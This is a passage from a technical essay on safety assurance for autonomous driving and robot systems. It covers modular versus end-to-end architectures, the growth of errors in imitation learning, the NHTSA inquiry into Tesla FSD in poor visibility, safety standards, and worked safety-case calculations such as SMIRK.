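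Modules also make it possible to combine redundant systems. Slides by Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, describe a primary system that locates the lane, a guardian that checks whether its output is valid, and a fallback that locates the lane independently. The result is wrong only if two of the three fail together. If each fails with probability ε and the failures are independent, the probability of a wrong result is at most 3ε², or three in a million for ε = 0.1%. But misses by the camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues compared had a correlation of about 0.4. With that correlation and the same ε, any given pair would fail together about 0.04% of the time, 400 times as often as if their failures were independent.

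A more basic problem with testing modules separately is that the results apply to the whole car only if each module receives the kind of input it was tested with. Separate tests also don't measure the product of error growth and closed-loop gain, and the loop's stability can depend on that product.

### What companies use

"End-to-end" can describe how engineers train a system as well as how they divide it. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer that a system can have modules and still be trained end to end, according to Understanding AI. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a system, in which components exchange *embeddings*, lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns during training. Training passes corrections back through all the components. The model also outputs explicit objects and road elements that other software can check.

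NVIDIA runs two complete systems side by side in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which requires driver supervision. An end-to-end model does the main driving, while a classical safety system adds redundancy and limits. According to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the company's driving software. If this evaluator chooses between the two systems, the design resembles Simplex, with a neural network as the high-performance controller.

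Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes a system that uses separate models for sensing, planning and acting, and adds RSS, a set of fixed rules for things like safe following distance. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* describes Wayve, a British company that has favoured a single network since 2017 and sells its software to carmakers.

| Company | What plans the driving | What limits or checks it |
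|---|---|---|
| Tesla | One network trained from sensor input to controls | A supervising driver, in the version sold to owners |
| Wayve | One large model | A "safety expert sub-system", with few public details |
| Waymo | A fast sensor model and a slower vision-language model, feeding a shared decoder | A separate AI-based layer that checks every planned path |
| GM | A learned planner that uses both embeddings and decoded tracks and maps | Rules on physics, drivable space and safety margins |
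| NVIDIA | An end-to-end model | A parallel classical system |
| Mobileye | Separate models for each stage | RSS and redundant sensors and algorithms |

These descriptions come mostly from companies promoting their own designs. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". Waymo would benefit if buyers and regulators agreed with him. Understanding AI suspects that the differences are smaller than the companies suggest, since Waymo's system without its fast sensor model would look much like Tesla's or Wayve's.

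How much a checking layer helps depends on where it gets its information. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's checking layer as independent and says it tests paths against physical limits and traffic laws. But in the 2025 description, the decoder that generates the paths also produces signals for checking them, and the same sensor model supplies the objects for both. If that model missed a pedestrian, both the path and the check might fail to account for her. Waymo has not published enough to establish whether the checking layer has its own perception.

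NVIDIA's design separates the two more clearly. It pairs the end-to-end model with a safety-certified system that has its own perception and planning, so one could detect what the other misses. Glare or dirt blocking a shared camera would still affect both.

### How errors grow when a model copies a driver

A model trained to copy human drivers mostly sees the situations that good drivers get into. Once it makes a mistake, it may face a situation that none of them demonstrated and make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) summarizes Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell's result that a model that makes a mistake with probability ε in the expert's situations can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps.

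For example, suppose ε is 0.1% and a manoeuvre takes 100 steps. If one mistake did not lead to others, the model would make 0.1 mistakes per manoeuvre on average. In the worst case, the first mistake causes another at every later step. An early first mistake then leads to almost 100 in total and a late one to only a few, so the average is about five per manoeuvre, within the limit of ten. Doubling the length of the manoeuvre roughly quadruples the average. The 2010 paper's remedy is to let the model drive during training while an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches. The number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to T.

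This calculation counts each action as right or wrong, which suits a choice between "left" and "right" but not a steering angle. A model that steers 2.01 degrees when the expert steered 2 degrees is wrong at every step, so ε is 1 and the limit is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) measures the size of the errors instead. It proves that for some machines, the model's error when it controls the machine grows at least in proportion to 1.05^H times its training error, where H is the number of steps. That factor is about 11 after 50 steps, 130 after 100 and 17,000 after 200. The growth stops at a cap that depends on how abruptly the model's actions can change.

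This can happen even on machines that recover from disturbances by themselves. In a simplified example, a machine's offset halves at every step if nobody steers. The machine comes in two versions, which move in opposite directions when given the same steering command. An expert on the first version subtracts 0.9 times the offset, which, combined with the halving, leaves −0.4 times the original. On the second version, the same command adds 0.9 times the offset, so the offset grows by 40% per step. If the experts never drift, their demonstrations don't show which version the model is controlling. Doing nothing would be stable on either version, but in the actual proof a model that did nothing would fail to copy the expert's other actions. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually beat every learned policy that Simchowitz and colleagues tested.

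The result is a worst case, and the figure of 1.05 comes from machines constructed for the proof, not from measurements of cars. The result applies to models that learn only from demonstrations and whose output varies smoothly with the current state. Adding trial-and-error training in closed-loop simulation, as Waymo does, is one way to avoid the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues note that engineers can also restrict the model to policies that keep the machine stable. This requires knowing how the machine moves, which is the same knowledge that classical controllers use. The researchers also proved that, for machines that are unstable without control, no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary demonstrations avoids exponential growth in every case.

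*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that robotics laboratories already use. One is to add random noise to the expert's commands while recording, so the data includes recoveries from small deviations. The other, *action chunking*, has the model choose several actions at once and carry them out before using new observations. This breaks the cycle in which each small error immediately affects the next decision, but it works only if the machine is stable without the model's feedback. The machine also acts on older observations, so a chunk long enough to prevent drift could be too long to react to a pedestrian.

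### Tests of end-to-end driving models

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) is a simulator built from recordings of real drives. It redraws the camera images as the car moves and can place other road users in dangerous positions, in scenarios inspired by Europe's crash-avoidance tests. A planner earns full credit for avoiding a collision and partial credit for hitting the obstacle more slowly. End-to-end planners that did very well on ordinary recorded drives had "critical flaws" in these scenarios.

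*VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) used the same simulator to compare a driving model built on video prediction with UniAD and VAD, two well-known end-to-end planners that use cameras all around the car. The paper argues that the usual tests on recordings miss how one decision affects the next. Codevilla and colleagues' finding that steering error was only weakly linked to driving success supports this. In Schreier and colleagues' modular system, detection scores predicted driving performance much better. These last two studies used different routes and outcomes, so the gap may not be due to the architecture, but a modular system at least has a detection score to check.

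These tests show that end-to-end training doesn't guarantee good reactions to danger, but they don't establish that a modular system would do better with the same sensors, training data and scenarios. The research models are also older and smaller than those in commercial cars, and flaws in the redrawn images could cause some of the failures. Topan and colleagues look for such flaws by replaying a real drive in the simulator with the same software and measuring where the results differ.

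### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the most widely used end-to-end driving system under federal investigation. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into crashes in glare, fog and dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

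FSD has a runtime monitor that is meant to detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either did not detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Further crashes in Tesla's responses followed a similar pattern, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla updated the monitor after the fatal crash, but according to later analysis, the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. Because Tesla's data has gaps, NHTSA suspects there were more crashes.

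The regulator sent Tesla 24 requests for information in July 2026. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report citing the news site Electrek, describes two of the subjects. One is an internal Tesla document whose title translates as "radar saves us"; Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. The other is a 2024 change that turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. The investigation was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

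The missed vehicles look like perception failures, and changing the architecture can't recover what a blinded camera didn't record. The late alerts are closer to interface failures, because an earlier or louder warning could have let the driver take over. Even if one network connects the cameras to the steering, the driver still depends on the software for alerts. The crashes aren't a clean test of end-to-end driving, because some may have involved Tesla's older modular code, which the company replaced around the time of the first crash.

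### Robots with a learned model above a conventional controller

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs movements. It usually sends target positions for the hand or joints to a conventional controller. The controller drives the motors to reach those positions, often with a force proportional to the remaining distance and a damping term that opposes speed.

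Zhang and colleagues point out that a lower controller that tracks positions makes the system the model commands stable, because the effects of a small error in the targets die out. Action chunking depends on this stability. The classical controller still in these robots therefore partly explains why copying demonstrations works as well as it does.

The handover can still fail. Suppose a model underestimates a table's height and sets the hand's target 2 cm below the surface. A controller with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre presses on the table with 20 newtons, about the weight of a 2 kg bag. If engineers raise the stiffness to 5,000 for more accurate movements, the same target produces 100 newtons, even though the controller is following it correctly. A model trained on demonstrations recorded at one stiffness can therefore make a robot press too hard at another, unless the engineers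 retrain the model or limit the force.

Helix, which the humanoid-robot company Figure announced in February 2025, has another interface inside its learned part. A large vision-language model interprets the scene seven to nine times a second and passes a learned embedding to a much smaller network, which sets targets for the upper body 200 times a second. Figure trains the two together and gives the large model older images to match its delay on the robot, so the small network can learn to work with stale information. A delay much longer than in training could still cause trouble.

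Robots are also starting to use safety systems outside the learned model. *How NVIDIA is Building a Critical Safety Layer for Physical AI* (Blanchard, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics is the first company to use parts of NVIDIA's new robot safety system, in its Digit humanoid.

### Which interfaces remain

All of these designs still have to get data from sensors and send commands to a machine. NVIDIA sells one software layer that handles the sensors' different formats and data rates, and another that connects the driving software to the vehicle. A wrong time stamp can enter through the sensor layer no matter how the network was trained. Tesla's phantom braking in 2021 came from a fault in the link between two chips, and disrupted input could also have made an end-to-end network produce false output.

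A learned planner can command a maneuver that the car can't perform. If it learned to brake from data collected on dry roads, it may start braking too late on a wet one, just as a controller designed for dry roads would. The wheel-slip controller may detect the lack of grip at once, but the planner can use that information only if engineers have connected the two and included low-grip cases in training.

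Emergency braking adds another handover when it runs separately from the main system. A car with a learned driving system and a classical safety system needs a rule for which system's commands take priority. Uber's car had no such rule for its own software and Volvo's. The car also needs to signal to the learned system that the brakes are already on, or that system may plan as if the car were still travelling at full speed.

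End-to-end training removes some failures. A network that keeps its own memory of a scene doesn't have to erase a pedestrian's path when a label changes, and a planner can learn how much weight to give an uncertain detection. But the network may also learn to discard information it still needs. Waymo described its jointly trained system in December 2025, and in May 2026 one of its cars drove on after losing sight of the police officer who had told it to stop. Training the components together evidently wasn't enough to prevent this failure, though Waymo has not said which component lost the order.

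Other failures become harder to see. A network with no internal handover can't have an internal interface failure, so if its early layers detect a pedestrian and its later layers don't use that information, the resulting crash counts as a failure of the whole model. Designs that also output explicit objects, such as Waymo's and GM's, make this somewhat easier to investigate. However, their planners also receive embeddings, so a pedestrian can appear in the list of objects without having influenced the path.

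The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's software had recorded a class and a predicted path for the woman at each moment. A car with a purely end-to-end system might record only its sensor data and planned paths. Investigators could rerun the network with altered images to find out which changes affected its output, but they would have no record of a class or predicted path for her.

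## Standards and safety cases for the whole system

A company has to justify putting a vehicle on the road, whatever architecture it chooses. Safety engineers traditionally divide the vehicle into components, write requirements for each and check that each one meets them, but this approach can miss failures at the interfaces between components.

### How the standards divide the work

ISO 26262, the oldest of the main road-vehicle standards, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that a car that meets ISO 26262 can still be dangerous if it perceives its surroundings poorly. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on machine learning, and UL 4600 covers the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the whole product is acceptably safe for a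 stated use.

In the running example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 20 m/s. If a processor fault delays the camera image, ISO 26262 applies. If low sun makes a fault-free detector miss the vehicle, ISO 21448 applies, and if the training data contained too few such scenes, ISO/PAS 8800 applies too. The case is less clear when the detector always takes 0.3 seconds and the braking rule assumes no delay. ISO 21448 covers this in principle, because it includes badly specified functions, and a UL 4600 safety case should deal with timing. The gap is more in methods than in scope, because neither standard gives a formula for calculating limits on the detector's delay or misses from a braking distance.

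*The missing link* illustrates the gap with two sample claims from an earlier safety-case template. One is that a car averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other is that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not show how the detector's performance affects the crash rate.

| Standard or rule | What it covers | What it asks for at the handover | Status |
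|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in a car's electronics and software | Protection against faults that lose, corrupt or delay messages | Second edition, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Harm without a malfunction | Analysis of conditions in which working sensors and software mislead the car | Published 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Requirements for the network that follow from the vehicle's safety goals | Published 2024 |
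| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | An argument that includes perception, planning, control and timing | Third edition, 2023 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Machine learning in aircraft | Requirements and operating conditions passed down from the aircraft's systems | Still a draft in 2025 |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Reliable sensing wherever a safety function depends on it | Revised 2025 |
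| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU | Outside assessment of some safety components that use machine learning | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems | Left to the manufacturer's safety case | Open to objections until late January 2027 |

Aviation faces the hardest adjustment because its established software standards call for tracing every requirement down to the code, and requirements can't be traced to a neural network's weights in the same way. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing ARP6983/ED-324 to address this problem, and EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, opened a consultation on its own detailed AI proposals in late 2025.

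How reliable a robot's perception must be depends largely on whether it is part of a safety function. If a robot arm uses a camera only to find boxes, a fence can still protect people when the camera makes a mistake. If the camera also slows the arm when someone approaches, it must detect people as reliably as that safety function requires. The EU's new machinery rules single out safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning, but it is debatable whether that includes a network that stays fixed after training.

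### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions with similar technical content. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation binds the places that apply it, and those places recognise each other's approvals. They are likely to include the EU, Japan and South Korea. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that each country in a wider group, including the United States and China, can decide whether to use.

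The binding version, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect when that period ends unless more than a fifth of them object.

Manufacturers will have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They will need a safety case, an audited system for managing safety, tests in simulation and on real roads, and monitoring after launch. The working group's Japanese co-chair said the rules rely on these more than on strict pass-fail tests, according to session records on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Draft guidance listed there would let each manufacturer explain how it defines the competent driver.

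The rules apply to the whole driving task, so a manufacturer can't pass just by showing that its detector and its brake controller each work well. But regulators will have to judge the link between the two from whatever argument the manufacturer supplies. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles already take a similar approach, supplementing tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

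### From a braking distance to a limit on misses

Suppose the car in the running example can first see the stopped vehicle from 60 m away. The car needs 28.6 m to stop, which leaves 31.4 m, or about 1.6 seconds at 20 m/s. At ten frames a second, it covers 2 m per frame. If the detector misses the first 15 frames and detects the vehicle in the 16th, the car is 30 m away and can still stop. If the detector misses 16 frames, the car hits the vehicle at almost 3 m/s.

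This limit assumes that the brakes respond to the first detection at once. The rest of the system uses up some of the 15 frames:

| What the calculation allows for | Longest run of misses the car can tolerate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 frames |
| 0.3 s of processing delay | 12 frames |
| Also a tracker that waits for three detections | 10 frames |
| Also distances overestimated by up to 3 m | 9 frames |

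On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the car needs 50 m to stop. After the same allowances it has 47 m left, so it must drive more slowly even if the detector misses nothing. The perception team can't work out these limits from its own test data, because they depend on the brakes, the tracker and the speed.

The company then decides how often a longer run is acceptable. Suppose its target is at most one crash of this kind in 10 million hours, and the car meets such an obstacle once every 100 hours. The detector may then miss the first ten frames in no more than one approach in 100,000. Both detectors compared earlier miss 1% of frames. The one with independent misses easily meets this limit, but the one whose misses tend to continue would miss the first ten frames in about one approach in 260, almost 400 times the limit.

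Limiting the longest run of missed frames isn't quite enough, because separate gaps add up. After 15 misses in the simplest version of the example, the car has only 1.4 m to spare, and one more miss that interrupts the braking early would carry it up to 2 m further. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives a longer case in which a car's braking stops for 1.9 seconds and later for another 2.1 seconds. The car then brakes at its maximum of 8 m/s² and still hits the vehicle ahead at 6 m/s.

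### A safety case with the link filled in

*The missing link*, by Rick Salay, Krzysztof Czarnecki and colleagues, turns this kind of reasoning into a template. For each hazard, it multiplies three numbers:

- how often the dangerous situation arises
- how often perception then makes a sequence of errors that could cause a crash
- how often that sequence does cause one

Its worked example is the lidar detector described earlier, which must miss a stopped vehicle at least 14 times to cause a crash. The car travels at up to 40 km/h, and an approach lasts at most 55 frames. The calculation conservatively counts any approach with 14 or more misses as a crash, even if the misses are not consecutive.

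| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate after allowing for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |

Weighting each kind of scene by how common it is gives an upper bound of about one crash in 10,000 approaches. The example assumes a junction every 500 m, with a stopped vehicle at each one. At 40 km/h, that is 80 approaches an hour, or at most one crash every 125 hours. No company could put a car with that crash rate on the road, but the bound rests on cautious assumptions, so the real rate could be far lower.

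Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the ceiling, although the detector missed slightly fewer vehicles in them. Their share is high because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. Using the measured rates instead of the cautious ones would make the total more than 150 times lower, so labelling more crowded scenes could improve the safety case without changing the detector.

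A more serious weakness is that the calculation treats misses as independent. The paper acknowledges that this fails for unusual vehicles, because a detector that misses one in one frame will probably miss it in all the following frames. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 was never recognised, that alone would cause ten times as many crashes as the calculated ceiling allows.

### The SMIRK safety case

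Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a widely used method for building the machine-learning part of a safety case. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, preparing data, training, verification and deployment. The middle stages concern the model, while the first and last connect it to the vehicle. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to components that learn by trial and error. SACE, a companion method also from York, covers the whole autonomous system, including what it should do outside its intended operating conditions.

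*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) gives an example of a claim about the handover. In it, an automated truck leaves its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. One claim is that the truck measures those conditions correctly, and another is that it recognises when it has left them. The researchers added a third, that this recognition leads to a safe manoeuvre. The first two claims could both hold for a truck that recognises fog and keeps driving.

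SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians, is one of the few systems with a complete public safety case. Borg and colleagues built it in a simulator using AMLAS. It operates in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, on a rural road that is empty except for at most one pedestrian. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A runtime monitor then rejects images that don't resemble the training data, to keep the car from braking for harmless objects. Even for this simple setting, AMLAS requires 34 pieces of evidence.

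The table shows the main results from 208,884 test images that played no part in training.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Groups of five frames with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

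Borg and colleagues' conclusion that the system meets every requirement holds only with the looser limit in the last row. Under the requirement as written, the detector produces too many false detections alone and too many groups of misses with the monitor. These misses also cluster. If they were independent, only about 0.4% of the groups would contain two or more misses.

According to the published tables, the monitor added 2,762 misses, all within 50 m, and 92% of them were of one figure, a male road worker. No road worker appeared in the training images, which may explain why the monitor treated him as unfamiliar. If the three figures in the test set appeared equally often at close range, the system missed the road worker in 8% to 9% of the images that showed him there, which is above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues looked more closely at children, whom they considered the hardest group,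 and found that the system met the requirements for them.

The rest of SMIRK makes this worse because once the monitor has rejected an object, the system keeps rejecting it, whatever later frames show. After a single mistaken rejection, the car would never brake. At 70 km/h, the four-second trigger leaves about 2.6 seconds before the car must brake at 7 m/s², which is ample time to tolerate a few bad frames. The failure to brake would be an interface failure, because the system could recover if it let later detections overrule the rejection.

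The closed-loop tests did not reveal the problem. SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 to 20 m ahead. Four of the 25 scenarios involved the road worker, too few to expose an error that affects a small share of images.

SMIRK also illustrates the missing link between levels. Borg and colleagues checked the four-second trigger against braking distances, but they took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then tested whether it worked for SMIRK. All of this evidence comes from a simulator with eight human figures and a few geometric shapes, so it is a weak guide to how well the detector would work on a real road.

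### Writing down what each side can rely on

One way to prevent such mismatches is to write an explicit contract for each handover. *Robustness by Design* (Glukhov, Subbotin and Nurgaliev) proposes this for the software that controls the extremely hot plasma in fusion power plants. Some of that software is data-driven, such as a module that identifies how well the plasma is confined. The paper argues that contracts between such modules and those based on physics or rules of thumb should state where each module's output is valid, who is accountable for it and what happens when it can't be trusted.

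For the running example, a contract between the detector and the brake controller might contain these terms:

- **Conditions:** dry roads in daylight, at up to 20 m/s, with obstacles visible from at least 60 m.
- **Content:** the distance to the nearest obstacle in the lane and the time the camera took the image.
- **Accuracy:** distances overestimated by no more than 3 m, and no more than 0.3 seconds old on arrival.
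- **Misses:** no more than nine in a row when an obstacle first comes into view, except in one approach in 100,000.
- **Fallback:** if the detector reports that it can't meet these terms, the controller slows the car to 10 m/s.
- **Responsibility:** the perception team answers for the detector's figures, and the control team for braking at 7 m/s².

The perception contracts described earlier are a mathematical version of the same idea. A less formal engineering contract can still be useful. This one would have exposed the wet-road problem at the design stage, because rain is outside its conditions.

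A contract can't ensure that a component meets its terms. For example, the images on Ingenuity's sixth flight had time stamps, but they were wrong. Software has to check such terms during operation where it can, and engineers need evidence that the rest are met. The limit on misses is particularly hard to check during operation, because the controller can't count misses of an obstacle that perception never reported.

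### The limits of testing, and layered defence

Testing alone can't supply that evidence for very rare failures. After n hours without a failure, a company can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n per hour, by the calculation used earlier for fatalities. To show that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁸ per hour, it needs about 300 million hours without a failure, or about 474 million if one failure occurs. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are only about 10 million hours at an average of 20 mph.

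Deriving a requirement for perception can make the test much smaller. In the running example, showing that the detector exceeds its limit on misses in at most one approach in 100,000 takes 300,000 approaches in which it never exceeds that limit. At about 1.5 seconds each, the recordings would total only 125 hours. This reduction depends on the estimate that the car meets such an obstacle once every 100 hours. The approaches also have to be as varied as those on the road, because 300,000 approaches to the same van would show very little about other vehicles.

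Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that for conventional systems that must fail less than once in a billion demands, engineers supplement tests with a near-complete understanding of how the system works. They consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning, because its internal workings come from training and are too opaque. They recommend trusting the learned parts as little as possible and surrounding them with layers of simpler systems, some of which engineers can verify by conventional means.

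Like many safety filters, a guard for a self-driving car usually depends on learned perception. One proposal is to use different kinds of guards, divide the operational design domain into much smaller ones, and use simpler systems to guard the learned guards. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail independently, and the overlap between camera and lidar misses suggests that they often won't.

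Bloomfield and Rushby list the 737 MAX crashes among failures caused by unexpected interactions between working components, but they concentrate on failures of AI components because these are still unreliable enough to be a major source of trouble. On that view, a company with a limited safety budget may gain more from improving its detector than from improving the interface between the detector and the controller.

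### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should try to show it is unsafe instead. The best-known example is the RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger and become a paperwork exercise, in which many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

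Defenders reply that this was a bad safety case and that the method can be improved. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and clearer. *The missing link* follows Rushby's suggestion that every internal step should be a logical deduction, so that judgement enters only where test results support the lowest claims. It also describes a template by Bloomfield and colleagues in which reviewers look for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, which is close to what Leveson wants.

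HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) recommends safety cases over fixed rules for automated vehicles because the technology is changing quickly and no standard method of assurance exists. For example, a fixed rule written for Uber's object classes would not apply to a network without object classes.

There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988, but it also changed the regulator and the inspections, so it is hard to attribute any later improvement to safety cases alone. The record of automated vehicles is too short to compare companies that use safety cases with companies that don't.

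SMIRK also provides modest evidence that a detailed safety case can help outsiders find problems. Because Borg and colleagues published the requirements, tests and results together, an outsider can find the changed limit and the rejected road worker. Carmakers rarely publish their safety cases in such detail. Under the UN rules, the authorities that review those cases will be best placed to find such problems.
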